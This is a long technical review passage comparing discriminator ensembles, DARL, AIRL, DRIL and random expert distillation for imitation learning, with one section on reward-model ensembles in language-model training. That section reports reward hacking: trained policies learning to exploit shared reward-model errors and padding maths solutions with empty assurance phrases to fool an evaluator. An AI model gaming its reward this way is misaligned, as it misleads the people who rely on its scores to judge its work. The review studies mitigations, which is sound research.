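| One discriminator, pooled data | 1,798 / 959 | 3,287 / 1,257 | 3,689 / 2,998 | 3,614 / 2,857 |
| One discriminator per environment | 1,616 / 845 | 3,210 / 1,289 | 3,572 / 2,673 | 3,314 / 2,317 |

On Hopper, RIME's worst result was better than the average result of any other method. RIME also did well when gravity and mass varied together. In that test it used 16 discriminators and practiced only at the four most extreme combinations, and its lowest return on Hopper was 2,431, compared with 712 for one discriminator with pooled data.

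These gains come from varied data, so they aren't evidence that varied starting weights help. RIME's discriminators disagree because they compare the learner with different experts, and an expert in low gravity moves differently. They would still disagree with unlimited data and perfect training, while the members of an ordinary ensemble would converge on the same density ratio. The version with shared layers supports this reading. It uses one network with N outputs for each environment, which leaves little room for random differences between members, and it did about as well as the full version. Having several discriminators did not help by itself. On all four robots, using one discriminator per environment gave a lower mean return than using a single discriminator.

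Practising under varied physics also mattered. When Chae and colleagues used several experts but let the learner practise only under normal physics, the learner did better than ordinary GAIL but still coped poorly when the physics changed.

The table also gives some evidence on whether to judge steps or whole trajectories. The third method differs from RIME mainly in that it picks the expert that is least favourable on average in each environment, while RIME picks the least favourable expert at every step. RIME did better on all four robots. A stepwise minimum can in principle reject a good plan, but here it evidently did more good than harm.

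RIME needs an expert for each version of the environment. An ordinary ensemble is attractive because it needs only one set of demonstrations, but RIME's results give no reason to expect the same protection from it.

### Policies that exploit reward errors

In language-model training, a reward model has much the same role as a discriminator. It usually learns from people's choices between pairs of answers, then scores new answers while the language model trains. Most systems keep the reward model fixed during this training, so its errors persist and the language model can learn to exploit them.

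In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) used a reward model with 7 billion parameters as a stand-in for human judgment. They used it to label the training data for much smaller reward models, and later to check whether the answers those models scored highly were actually better. Each ensemble had five members, which were built on the same pretrained network, trained on the same data, and differed only in the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the data.

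When the reward models were used only to pick the best of up to 12,500 answers, ensembles improved the final score by about 30% over a single model. With a quarter of the training labels deliberately wrong, the gain rose to about 75%. This is good evidence that random differences between members can help with faulty labels, even when all members are trained on the same ones. But with these noisy labels, using the mean reward to choose from more and more answers eventually made the chosen answers worse. Choosing by the minimum reward, or by the mean minus a multiple of the variance, avoided this.

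Exploitation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. The two cautious rules reduced it but stopped it only when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the original language model. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times larger, which noticeably lowered the quality of the answers.

A formula from Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, shows why the penalty and the ensemble work well together. If β is the weight of the penalty, the ideal trained policy gives an answer y the probability

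π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

where π₀ is the original model. If β is 0.1 and the reward model overrates an answer by 1, the answer becomes e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times too likely relative to a correctly rated one. Averaging five models with independent errors of typical size 1 leaves an error of about 0.45, and the factor falls to 90. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the remaining error is 0.92 and the factor is still about 9,900.

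Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that as the number of independently drawn reward models n grows, the policy's true reward approaches a limit at a rate of 1/√n. This limit is the best achievable reward if the models are right on average. If they share a bias, the limit is the reward that results from that bias, and adding models only brings the policy's reward closer to it.

### Shared errors survive

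How similar an ensemble's members are depends on where in training their randomness enters. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five language models with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model. The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on familiar data. On new answers they often disagreed, especially if they came from different pretraining runs. When two such models scored the same 16 answers, they gave their highest score to different answers more than half the time.

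In a summarisation task, summaries chosen by a single reward model beat the original model's summaries 85.3% of the time. Ensembles that differed only in fine-tuning seed raised this to 87.3%, and ensembles that differed in pretraining seed raised it to 90%. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found that one reward model with three final layers performed about as well as three complete reward models. Both results would make sense if complete models built on the same pretrained network are so similar that separate copies add little.

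Eisenstein and colleagues found only small differences between aggregation rules, and the mean was usually the best or close to it. Their results support cautious rules less than those of Coste and colleagues do. Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences instead of labels from a larger model, and their reward models shared errors that no rule based on disagreement could detect. In one task, lists made up about 8% of the answers in the human data, but about half of the answers after training against an ensemble. In another, summaries doubled in length. In a third, which rewarded factual accuracy, the policy learned to leave out numbers. Every ensemble member gave higher rewards to these changes, probably because all of them extrapolated in the same direction far from their training data.

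Even very different models can share a weakness. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) trained a language model on school mathematics without an answer key. The reward was the log-probability an evaluator model assigned to "Yes" when asked whether the solution was correct. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, but with much longer training it collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to pad its solutions with phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

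Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the log-probabilities of four evaluators from different developers: the model in training and three frozen models. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training. Averaging logarithms penalises disagreement somewhat, as it does with log D, but this didn't help because most of the evaluators gave high scores to the same empty phrases. Showing the evaluator the true answer for 1% of the problems prevented most of the damage.

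### What changes when the reward keeps retraining

Retraining on the learner's newest behaviour corrects discriminators, whereas fixed reward models get no such correction. In the case where answers turned into lists, if an expert wrote lists 8% of the time and the learner 50%, a retrained discriminator that used only the format would give lists log-odds of log(0.08/0.50), or about −1.8. This would lower the reward for lists, even with a single discriminator. The failures of fixed ensembles are therefore weak evidence that discriminators would fail in the same way during normal adversarial training. In Rentschler and Roberts's experiment, the evaluator changed along with the policy, but it isn't a counterexample because nothing in its training marked the padded solutions as wrong.

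The successes of fixed ensembles also carry over only partly. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models disagreed more as the policy moved away from their training data, which provides a signal that a cautious rule can act on. Discriminators that retrain on the policy's new behaviour will probably come to agree about it. The convergence proof also assumes fixed reward models drawn independently, but discriminators influence one another through the policy they share.

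The language-model evidence is most relevant when retraining can't correct the reward. This happens between updates, once the discriminators are frozen, and when the discriminators lack the input to detect an error.

The results on pretraining suggest an easy experiment for discriminators that work from camera images. These discriminators often start from a pretrained vision network, and giving each ensemble member a different one might produce more useful disagreement than giving them all the same network with different final layers.

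## Does an ensemble reward still work in a changed environment?

A frozen ensemble reward can train a good policy in a changed environment, but in DARL, the best-documented case, a separate component handled the change. The ensemble was there because a discriminator may no longer detect bad behaviour by the end of training. DARL's ensemble also consists of saved copies of one discriminator, so its success is weak evidence for using independently initialised discriminators.

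### The frozen-reward test

Researchers check whether a learned reward transfers in four steps:

1. Run adversarial training on the expert's demonstrations in a source environment.
2. Freeze the learned reward and discard the policy.
3. Train a new policy from random weights on the frozen reward, in the same environment or an altered one.
4. Score the new policy with the true reward, which neither round of training used.

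For a walking robot, the change might be stronger gravity or a damaged leg. The test is harder than ordinary imitation because the new policy starts by falling over, and the frozen reward has to guide it from there without being corrected. A reward can therefore fail even in an unchanged environment.

Two comparisons help interpret the result. A policy trained on the true reward in the altered environment shows what performance is achievable there. Running the old policy in that environment without retraining shows whether the change was large enough to matter.

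### What AIRL guarantees

Fu and colleagues designed AIRL to learn rewards that still work when the environment changes. They call a reward *disentangled* from a set of environments if, in each of them, it leads to the same optimal policy as the true reward.

AIRL's simplest discriminator doesn't learn a reward that still works in a changed environment. Suppose a wall in a maze blocks the right-hand path, so the expert turns left at a junction 99% of the time. The learned function f settles at the log-probability of the expert's action, which is −0.01 for left and −4.61 for right. If the wall moves to the left-hand path, the frozen reward still favours turning left, which is now blocked.

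The state-only version, f = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s), avoids this by keeping only g for later use. In suitable deterministic environments, g recovers a state-only true reward and h recovers the optimal long-run value, each up to a constant. In the maze, h accounts for the left-hand path being better, so g can reward only the goal. Someone who moves the wall can discard h and train a new policy on g.

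To see which environments are suitable, let b(s) be the difference between the learned and the true reward. Both rewards explain the same expert only if some function u satisfies

b(s) = γu(s′) − u(s)

for every state s′ that can follow s. The left side doesn't depend on s′, so u must be equal for all the states that can follow s. Fu and colleagues call two such states linked, and links can form chains. If chains connect all states, u is constant and so is b, which means that the learned reward is correct up to a constant. A robot that can only alternate left and right steps doesn't meet this condition, because each state has only one successor. If it can also stand still, it does.

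Fu and colleagues also prove a converse. A reward that is disentangled from every possible environment can depend only on the state.

In their maze experiment, only AIRL with a state-only reward consistently reached the goal after the wall moved. They also disabled and shrank the two front legs of a simulated four-legged robot. With the state-only reward, the robot learned to turn round and crawl on its hind legs, and scored 130.3. The old GAIL policy didn't move forward and scored −58.8. A policy trained on the true reward scored 315.5, so the state-only reward still fell well short of the achievable performance.

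Restricting the reward to states can also hurt ordinary imitation. On HalfCheetah, AIRL scored 1,840 with a reward that could depend on actions and 892 with a state-only reward, probably because the true reward there doesn't depend only on the state.

None of these experiments used an ensemble. Averaging several state-only rewards would preserve the guarantee, since each is correct up to a constant. But averaging wouldn't create the guarantee for unrestricted rewards, because every well-trained member of the ensemble learns the same values at the junction, −0.01 and −4.61.

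### The random-matrix analysis

Several later attempts to transfer AIRL's rewards had poor results. In *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024) argue that the reinforcement learning algorithm caused these results, not AIRL itself.

They replace the linking condition with one on the matrix P, which contains the transition probabilities between states under the optimal policy. They conclude that a state-only reward is correct up to a constant if γ is close to 1 and P − I has rank |S| − 1, where I is the identity matrix and |S| is the number of states. The rank is the number of linearly independent rows, and it can't exceed |S| − 1 here because each row of P − I sums to zero.

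Nobody knows P for a real robot, so Zhang and colleagues treat it as random. They draw each row from a flat Dirichlet distribution, which makes every possible set of probabilities equally likely. They then prove that one singular value of P − I is zero and that, with high probability, the others differ from 1 by at most roughly |S|^(−1/4), or about 0.14 for 2,500 states. The rank condition therefore holds by a wide margin. The result still holds with a few known obstacles, but in their simulations the singular values moved away from 1 as the obstacles widened.

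The proof appears to have a gap. It starts from the equation (γP − I)u = b and shows that u must be constant when b is zero. But b is the unknown error in the reward, so we can choose any u and calculate a b that fits. The requirement that the equation hold for each action separately rules out most choices of u, but P averages over the actions.

When transitions are random, neither Fu and colleagues' linking condition nor the condition that P − I has rank |S| − 1 is sufficient for recovering the reward. Both hold in an environment like Kim and colleagues', where actions have no effect on the next state, if all next states are equally likely. Yet nothing about the reward can be learned from the expert's behaviour there. Rewards can still be recovered in random environments if different actions lead to different distributions of next states.

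The flat Dirichlet distribution is also a poor model of how a robot moves. It makes a jump to any state about equally likely, while a real robot moves very little in one control step. For an agent that moves left or right with equal probability on a ring of 100 squares, the smallest non-zero singular value of P − I is about 0.002, far below 1.

The experiments are more useful than the theory. Zhang and colleagues compared two reinforcement learning algorithms. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) learns only from the current policy's experience, while soft actor-critic (SAC) also reuses old experience. They tested transfer between mazes and from a normal four-legged robot to versions with disabled or lengthened legs. Learning the reward with PPO and then training the new policy with SAC worked nearly as well as training on the true reward in all five tests. Rewards learned with SAC transferred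 poorly. A transfer test can therefore fail because the reward is bad, because the algorithm used to learn the reward is unsuitable, or because the one used to train the new policy is.

### Why a finished discriminator can reward bad behaviour

*Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*, which introduced DARL in 2022, also reports that GAIL's final discriminator gave higher rewards to poor behaviour than to good behaviour on HalfCheetah, even though the environment had not changed. The examples of both came from a separate policy at successive stages of learning from the true reward.

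An example shows how the discriminator loses this information. Suppose that falling makes up 50% of the learner's steps in the first fifth of training and 0.1% afterwards, while a good stride makes up 0.1% at first and 5% afterwards. The expert's shares are 0.1% and 5% throughout. With ideal discriminators and GAIL's reward, −log(1 − D), the rewards are:

| Reward used | Falling | Good stride |
|---|---|---|
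| Early discriminator | 0.002 | 3.93 |
| Final discriminator | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Average over the whole run | 0.55 | 1.34 |
| One discriminator trained on all the learner's past steps | 0.01 | 0.81 |

The final discriminator estimates the density ratio correctly, since the learner now behaves like the expert, but its reward can't train a new policy to stop falling. If falls disappear from the training data, the discriminator is no longer trained to give them a low reward, and it may reward them more than a good stride. Averaging the discriminators from the whole training run ranks good strides above falls again, and so does keeping the learner's old experience in the training data.

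### DARL's encoder and saved discriminators

DARL extends GAIL with an encoder that removes information about the environment's physics from the discriminator's input, and with an average over saved discriminators that counteracts forgetting.

The encoder turns the state into 64 numbers and the action into 16, which together form a code z. The discriminator receives only z. Another network, q, learns to predict the next state s′ from z, and the encoder learns to make this difficult. Its penalty is

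average of log q(s′|z) − average of log q(shuffled s′|z)

where each shuffled s′ comes from another step. If z reveals the next state, the averages might be −1 and −6, so the penalty is 5. If z reveals nothing about it, both might be −4 and the penalty is 0. When q is accurate enough, the penalty is an upper bound on the mutual information between z and the next state, which measures how much one reveals about the other.

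This helps because a reward can absorb shaping from the old environment only if it contains information about where each action led. But the encoder can't remove all information about a robot's next state without also losing most of its information about the current state, because the two states are so similar. A weight η balances removing information about the next state against keeping information about the current one.

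For the second remedy, DARL saves the discriminator and its encoder every five iterations for 500 iterations, which gives 100 copies. The final reward is the average of −log(1 − D) over these copies. During the first round of training, the policy learns from the current discriminator alone.

A revised version of the paper from June 2024 covers both state-only rewards and rewards that depend on actions. The figures here are from the original version, which used eight expert trajectories for each of four simulated robots.

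### Reward consistency under changed gravity

To compare rewards, the paper trains a new policy on each frozen reward and measures *reward consistency*, the share of policy updates in which the return under the learned reward and the return under the true reward move in the same direction. If the learned return rises from 10 to 12 while the true return falls from 500 to 480, the update is inconsistent. A reward unrelated to the task would score about 0.5.

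In the changed environments, each episode used one of 20 gravity settings between about half and nearly twice the normal strength. The results were:

| Task | DARL | AIRL, state only | AIRL, state and action | GAIL | GAIL with replay buffer | VAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.65 | 0.32 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| Hopper | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
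| Walker2d | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.69 |

VAIL, a version of GAIL that limits how much information reaches the discriminator, came closest to DARL, scoring 0.87 on Hopper. On Ant, GAIL scored 0.26, so improvements under its reward usually made the robot worse at the real task.

The measure has two weaknesses. It counts a tiny change as much as a large one, and it tests each reward only on the policies that reward produced. If a policy collapses early, most of its training consists of small fluctuations, where agreement is largely due to chance.

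The policies' returns still support the same ranking. Policies trained on DARL's reward did about as well as those trained on the true reward and learned faster, while training on the rival rewards failed. AIRL may have done badly partly because all methods used PPO in the second round, and Zhang and colleagues found that SAC works better there.

DARL did worse when the joints' damping changed along with gravity. On Ant, its return was far below that of the old GAIL policy transferred without retraining. The paper suggests that removing information about physics is harder when states and actions have many dimensions.

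### What each remedy contributed

The paper also tested DARL without some of its parts. GAIL, which has neither remedy, trained policies that matched the expert in the original environment. But forgetting alone damaged its reward so much that, once frozen, the reward couldn't train a new policy to that level even under normal gravity.

On HalfCheetah, the ensemble helped but couldn't replace the encoder's penalty. Without the penalty, saved discriminators could train a new policy under normal gravity, but a policy trained with them under changed gravity learned nothing. With the penalty, saving discriminators more often improved results in both settings.

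Averaging can't remove an error that all ensemble members share. If each member's reward is the true reward plus a shaping term with potential Φₖ, the average is the true reward plus a shaping term with the mean potential. Different potentials might partly cancel, but all 100 discriminators learned about movement under the same gravity, so they probably encode similar information about it.

The encoder needed careful tuning. The weight η ranged from 0.0003 for Hopper and Walker2d to 0.01 for HalfCheetah and 1 for Ant. Too small a weight left information about physics in the reward, while too large a weight removed useful information. On Hopper under normal gravity, setting η to zero worked better. Someone without access to the true reward would have no obvious way to choose η.

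The replay buffer also counters forgetting, so it can be partly compared with the ensemble. It held all five million steps from GAIL's run and improved consistency on three of the four robots. But this version of GAIL had no encoder, so comparing it with DARL can't show whether saving old discriminators works better than saving old experience.

Demonstrations from other environments address the dependence on physics more directly, as they did for RIME's policies. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), all methods performed similarly when the environments revealed the same information about the reward. As the environments became more different, GAIL, behavioural cloning and inverse reinforcement learning increasingly stalled if their demonstrations came from only one of them. The paper's active method chooses where to request the next demonstration,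 and in the most irregular sets it favoured environments whose rewards transferred well to the others, along with the one that differed most from the rest. Training a larger ensemble in a single environment wouldn't remove the bias from that environment, because the bias doesn't come from random starting weights.

### Why saved copies are not independent hypotheses

In the flat-floor example, the discriminator's weight on step height keeps its starting value throughout training. All 100 copies saved during a run share that weight, so it causes no disagreement about a stair, whereas five independently initialised discriminators disagreed by 1.09. The saved copies do disagree about falling, with rewards between 0.002 and 0.69, even though the early copies had plenty of data on falls. Disagreement between saved copies therefore reflects how the learner changed, and it can miss uncertainty about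 rewards that the demonstrations don't determine.

The theory behind saving discriminators supports this reading. In *Reward-Consistent Dynamics Models Are Strongly Generalizable for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) adapted the idea to learned simulators. They train a discriminator to tell recorded transitions from generated ones, then freeze it and use its score to choose among a simulator's predictions. When two networks train against each other, the latest discriminator may keep circling the best solution while the average over all rounds approaches it. They prove that after T rounds the average falls short of the best discriminator by at most a constant divided by √T, so quadrupling the number of rounds halves the bound. The proof covers tabular and linear functions, not deep networks.

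The average thus approximates a single best discriminator. If a logit alternates between 1 and −1 around a correct value of 0, the average is right, but the standard deviation is 1 however many demonstrations there are, so it does not measure uncertainty about the reward.

Luo and colleagues also measured how much averaging helps on a simulated refrigerator. Across all temperatures and power settings, the simulator's average error was 0.226 degrees without the filter, 0.141 with the last discriminator and 0.127 with the average of the saved ones. The last discriminator alone achieved 86% of the average's improvement. This was a toy task with one temperature variable and one control, but it shows that a final discriminator isn't always as useless as GAIL's was on HalfCheetah.

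### The missing comparison

No work up to late 2026 appears to compare saved and independently initialised discriminators at equal size in the frozen-reward test. Simply comparing 20 saved copies with 20 independent discriminators from the end of training would mix up two differences, since the groups differ in both their starting weights and when they were saved. Four rewards would separate them:

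| Reward | Starting weights | Saved |
|---|---|---|
| One final discriminator | One set | At the end |
| 20 copies from one run | One set | At 20 different times |
| 20 independent discriminators | 20 sets | At the end |
| 20 independent discriminators | 20 sets | Each at a different time |

All discriminators should use the same encoder and penalty. They should also train on the same stream of learner experience, recorded from a separate GAIL run so that no ensemble influences its own data. Comparison with a fifth reward, from one discriminator with a replay buffer, would show whether an ensemble is needed.

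The experimenter would freeze each reward and train new policies with SAC under normal and changed gravity, repeating the whole procedure at least ten times. They should measure reward consistency on one fixed set of policies, from clumsy to skilled, rather than on the policies each reward produces.

If forgetting is the main problem, both ensembles whose members were saved at different times should do well, and the independent discriminators saved at the end should fail almost as badly as a single one. If random errors in individual networks matter more, both independent ensembles should beat the copies from one run. One could also subtract each ensemble's standard deviation from its mean reward before training the new policies. This penalty should help independent discriminators more if their disagreement identifies unreliable rewards better than disagreement between the saved copies.

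## How does discriminator disagreement compare with other signs of unfamiliar behaviour?

Discriminators disagree about how to classify a step, and their disagreement changes whenever they train on new behaviour from the learner. Other methods measure how far a step lies from the demonstrations and use that measure as the reward itself. Two of them, disagreement-regularised imitation learning (DRIL) and random expert distillation, fix the reward before the learner starts to practise. None of the experiments on these methods included an ensemble of discriminators, so any comparison must rely mostly on how the methods work.

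### DRIL: cloned policies that agree or disagree

Brantley, Sun and Henaff (2020), in *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning*, set out to stop the errors of behavioural cloning from compounding. They clone five policies, each from its own resample of the demonstrations. In familiar states the clones should act alike, while in unfamiliar ones they have no common data to fit. The measure of unfamiliarity is the variance of the probabilities that the E clones give to the learner's action:

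C(s,a) = (1/E) Σᵢ (πᵢ(a|s) − π̄(a|s))²

where π̄ is the clones' average. If they give an action probabilities of 0.88, 0.89, 0.90, 0.91 and 0.92, the variance is 0.0002. If they give it 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the variance is 0.08. The reward is +1 when C is at or below a threshold and −1 when it is above. The threshold is the 98th percentile of C on the demonstrations, so about 2% of the expert's own steps would earn −1.

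The learner alternates between reinforcement learning on this reward and further cloning of the demonstrations. It needs the cloning because agreement shows only that a step is familiar. Brantley and colleagues describe an expert who, in one state on the way to a goal, steps back 10% of the time. With enough data, all the clones learn this probability and so agree. A learner that always steps back then keeps a high reward but never reaches the goal. A discriminator would penalise this learner because it compares how often the expert and the learner take each step. If expert and learner visited the state equally often, the discriminator's log-odds for stepping back would be log 0.1, or about −2.3.

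Brantley and colleagues also prove a bound on regret, which here means the learner's extra cost compared with the expert's. Cloning with an average error of ε can have a regret of εT² over an episode of T steps. DRIL's regret is at most

3uκεT

if the class of policies contains the expert's and the optimiser gets within ε of the best value. The factor u is the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over afterwards. To find κ, divide the states into a familiar set and the rest. Take the largest factor by which any policy could visit a familiar state more often than the expert does, and divide it by the clones' smallest variance outside the set. The division of states that gives the lowest result determines κ.

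In their three-state example, the clones' probabilities in the one unvisited state are random numbers between 0 and 1 with a variance of 1/12, so κ is at most about 12. With u = 1, the bound is 36εT, which is better than εT² for episodes longer than 36 steps. But the clones in this example come from a Bayesian posterior, and real networks may disagree less. κ is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing if some policy can reach even one state that the expert never visits and where the clones agree exactly on an action's probability.

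The experiments on Atari games show how much each part contributes. These scores come from learners with three expert trajectories:

| Training signal | Space Invaders | Breakout | Beam Rider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning and disagreement | 556 | 287 | 2,033 |
| The same, with dropout instead of five clones | 581 | 205 | 2,125 |
| The same, with the raw variance as a penalty | 422 | 71 | 1,266 |
| Disagreement only | 102 | 78 | 538 |
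| Cloning only | 257 | 3 | 690 |

The raw variance may do worse because it makes every reward negative, which encourages the learner to end the game early. GAIL achieved nothing useful on these games, even after a search over learning rates and the number of discriminator updates. Brantley and colleagues acknowledge that more sophisticated adversarial training might have worked. The results were closer on six continuous control tasks. DRIL did about as well as cloning on most of them, and GAIL was somewhat better than DRIL on two and worse on two others.

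Arulkumaran and Lillrank tested DRIL without its cloning updates to compare the rewards alone. Without those updates, DRIL beat plain cloning on only one of four simulated robots, and on HalfCheetah it scored −1,416, compared with 509 for cloning. These results fit the table's poor scores for disagreement alone.

### When the reward is almost always positive

*Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning for Image-Based Continuous Control with Gaussian and Beta Policies* (Petrazzini and Antonelo, 2026) tests DRIL on a racing game. The learner sees images and sets two values between −1 and 1, one for steering and one for throttle and brake combined. A Gaussian learner draws its actions from a bell curve, and the program clips any that fall outside the range. A Beta learner draws its actions from a distribution that stays within the range. All five clones were Gaussian for both learners.

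With Beta learners, the clones' variance often stayed below the threshold even when the car drove badly or left the track. The learner therefore earned +1 for most of the first 1,000 steps, the period Petrazzini and Antonelo examined. This reward hardly distinguishes good actions from bad ones, but reinforcement learning still moves the policy away from its cloned starting point.

The formula for continuous actions may be partly responsible. It computes uncertainty as aᵀΣa, where a is the learner's action and Σ is the covariance of the clones' actions. If the clones' steering has a variance of 0.25, a full turn of the wheel (a = 1) scores 0.25 and a slight turn (a = 0.1) scores 0.0025. A car coasting straight ahead with both controls at zero scores zero, however much the clones disagree about where to steer. Gaussian learners tend to draw larger actions, which raises their scores.

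The policies also got worse with long training. The scores below are means over 100 tracks, and the experts scored about 900:

| Expert and number of demonstrations | Learner | Cloning | Best DRIL checkpoint | Final DRIL policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, 1 | Beta | 216 | 348 | 143 |
| Beta, 1 | Gaussian | 75 | 341 | 184 |
| Gaussian, 20 | Gaussian | 437 | 802 | 218 |
| Beta, 20 | Beta | 794 | 738 | 267 |

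With one demonstration, the best DRIL checkpoint beat the best cloned policy of either kind by 61% with the Gaussian expert and 112% with the Beta expert. However, Petrazzini and Antonelo chose those checkpoints using the game's true score, which an imitation learner normally doesn't have. The Gaussian learners declined too, so a nearly constant reward can't fully explain the decline. Larger ensembles, wider networks and changes to the reward didn't prevent it. Each setting had only one main training run, so small differences between the scores mean little.

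### Random expert distillation

Wang, Ciliberto and colleagues (2019), in *Random Expert Distillation*, measure unfamiliarity with two networks. The first has random weights that never change, and it turns each state-action pair into a list of arbitrary numbers. The second, the predictor, learns to output the same numbers for the expert's pairs. Nothing trains it to get them right elsewhere, so its squared error L(s,a) tends to grow with distance from the demonstrations. The reward is

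r(s,a) = exp(−σL(s,a))

where σ is a constant that puts most of the expert's pairs close to 1. If σL is 0.05, the reward is 0.95, and if σL is 3, the reward is 0.05. The predictor may happen to get one number right on an unfamiliar pair, but it is unlikely to get the whole list right. One network thereby gains some of the protection that an ensemble gives against lucky agreement.

With four demonstrations per task, random expert distillation scored higher than GAIL on three simulated robots and lower on two, HalfCheetah and Walker2d. Its results varied less, and on Walker2d it scored 4,481 with a standard deviation of 21, while GAIL scored 4,878 with a standard deviation of 2,848.

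Wang and colleagues also trained a simulated car on one human demonstration. With random expert distillation, the car drove an average distance of 4,825 without a collision on a track of length 7,485, compared with 795 for GAIL and 1,033 for behavioural cloning. The car trained with GAIL often lost the ability to avoid an obstacle after the discriminator changed. The comparison favours random expert distillation, though, because only it and a close variant used an extra penalty for ending an episode far from the expert's behaviour.

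The reward gives little guidance far from the demonstrations. It is about 0.000000002 at σL = 20 and about 0.00005 at σL = 10, so halving the error makes no practical difference. On HalfCheetah and Ant, the method needed a cloned policy to start from, whereas GAIL could start from a random one. The reward would also be flat if the expert sometimes took every action in every state and the data were unlimited, because everything would then be familiar.

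A fixed reward saves time. On the Hopper robot, Arulkumaran and Lillrank needed about 34 minutes for a million training steps with either random expert distillation or a dropout version of DRIL, compared with 44 minutes with GAIL.

### Successors that track the learner

Coupled distributional random expert distillation adds a second predictor, which trains on the learner's own steps. Li, Huang and Su (2025), in *Coupled Distributional Random Expert Distillation for World Model Online Imitation Learning*, use a reward proportional to

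0.2·b_π − 0.8·b_E

where b_E measures how unfamiliar a pair is relative to the expert's data, and b_π does the same for the learner's. Suppose that early in training b_E is 5 for every step within reach. A habitual step with b_π = 1 then scores −3.8, while a new one with b_π = 5 scores −3. The learner therefore explores even where the expert's term is flat, as it would with a bonus for disagreement.

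Part of each b estimates how often a pair has occurred. The method has five fixed random networks, and each update trains the predictor to match one of them, chosen at random. After n visits to a pair, the best prediction is the average of the n targets drawn. In a simpler case with two equally likely targets, 1 and −1, the square of this average is 1 after one visit and, in expectation, 0.01 after 100. The squared average therefore estimates 1/n, which a single discriminator's output can't do. The count is only approximate for continuous joint angles.

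The predictors take their input from a world model, a learned simulator that compresses observations. On six robot-arm tasks with 100 demonstrations each, the method succeeded in 93% of attempts on average. IQ-MPC, an earlier adversarial method by the same three researchers that also uses a world model, succeeded in 35%, and IQ-Learn without a world model succeeded in 68%. On six tasks from another benchmark, the method and IQ-MPC did about equally well on three, but on two others IQ-MPC stopped performing well during long training. The method failed completely on high-dimensional tasks when Li and colleagues trained the reward on raw observations instead of the world model's compressed ones.

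Noise-guided transport keeps a single predictor but trains it adversarially. In Blondé, Candido Ramos and Kalousis (2026), in *Noise-Guided Transport*, h(s,a) is the predictor's error against a fixed random network, and training minimises

E_expert[h(s,a)] − E_π[h(s,a)]

This lowers the error on the expert's pairs and raises it on the learner's. The reward is exp(−h), so it changes throughout training, like GAIL's.

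If h can change by at most 1 per unit of distance, the largest gap between its averages over the learner's and the expert's behaviour is at most the earth mover's distance, which is the least total movement of probability needed to turn one behaviour into the other. Suppose the expert is always at position 0 and the learner moves from position 10 to position 5. The earth mover's distance falls from 10 to 5, but the Jensen–Shannon divergence behind GAIL stays at its maximum because the learner's and the expert's positions still don't overlap.

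The method reached expert level on simulated robots from one demonstration thinned to 50 steps, and it learned a humanoid gait from as few as 20. Among the baselines, only an adversarial method built on a diffusion model made progress on the humanoid. A baseline without the learner's term, which is roughly random expert distillation, did worse than the full method. So did one that kept the comparison with the learner and the earth mover's distance but replaced the prediction error with an ordinary network. Both the comparison with the learner and the random network therefore seem to help. However, Blondé and colleagues did not tune the baselines for individual tasks, while they gave their own method a different loss on the humanoid after simpler ones failed.

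### Distance from the demonstrations or unresolved classification?

Suppose a robot has demonstrations only from flat floors and then practises on stairs for 10,000 timesteps. DRIL's clones never train on data from this practice, so their disagreement about the stairs doesn't change. The predictor's error in random expert distillation doesn't change either, for the same reason. The discriminators' disagreement would probably shrink, because they do train on the learner's data.

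A fixed signal is therefore better suited to detecting situations the expert never showed. But its errors stay uncorrected, such as when the clones happen to agree on a bad action.

| Method | What the signal measures | Reward during training | Main cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminator ensemble | Unresolved classification | Changes | K discriminators trained every round | Members share an error, or agree once the learner has visited |
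| DRIL | Clones' disagreement about an action | Fixed | Five clones trained once | Clones agree in unfamiliar states, so the reward is nearly constant |
| Random expert distillation | Distance from the demonstrations | Fixed | One predictor trained once | Flat reward far from the expert |
| Coupled version | Distance from the demonstrations, with a bonus for novelty | Changes | Two predictors and a world model | Breaks down on raw, high-dimensional observations |
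| Noise-guided transport | Contrast between expert and learner | Changes | One predictor trained every round | Collapses without a limit on the networks' slopes |

None of these signals resolves reward ambiguity.

### Which method suits which task?

DRIL suits tasks with few demonstrations where a cloned policy is already fairly competent. Before training, it is worth running that policy to check that the reward turns negative when the policy makes mistakes. The user also needs a way to decide when to stop training.

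Random expert distillation works best with a consistent expert and a starting policy that already behaves somewhat like the expert. The coupled version is a better choice when the learner starts far away or the observations are complex, provided that training a world model is feasible. It may not need 100 demonstrations, since five were enough on the two tasks where Li and colleagues tried fewer. Noise-guided transport has the best evidence when demonstrations are extremely scarce and simulator practice is plentiful.

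An ensemble of discriminators makes most sense for someone who already uses adversarial imitation and wants to know where its current reward is poorly estimated, especially if each member trains on different recordings. They could run a fixed measure alongside the ensemble to detect situations missing from the demonstrations. Building such a measure into the reward is less certain to help. In Li and colleagues' tests, a method that combines the rewards from GAIL and random expert distillation failed to learn a humanoid walk, while the coupled version came close to the expert.
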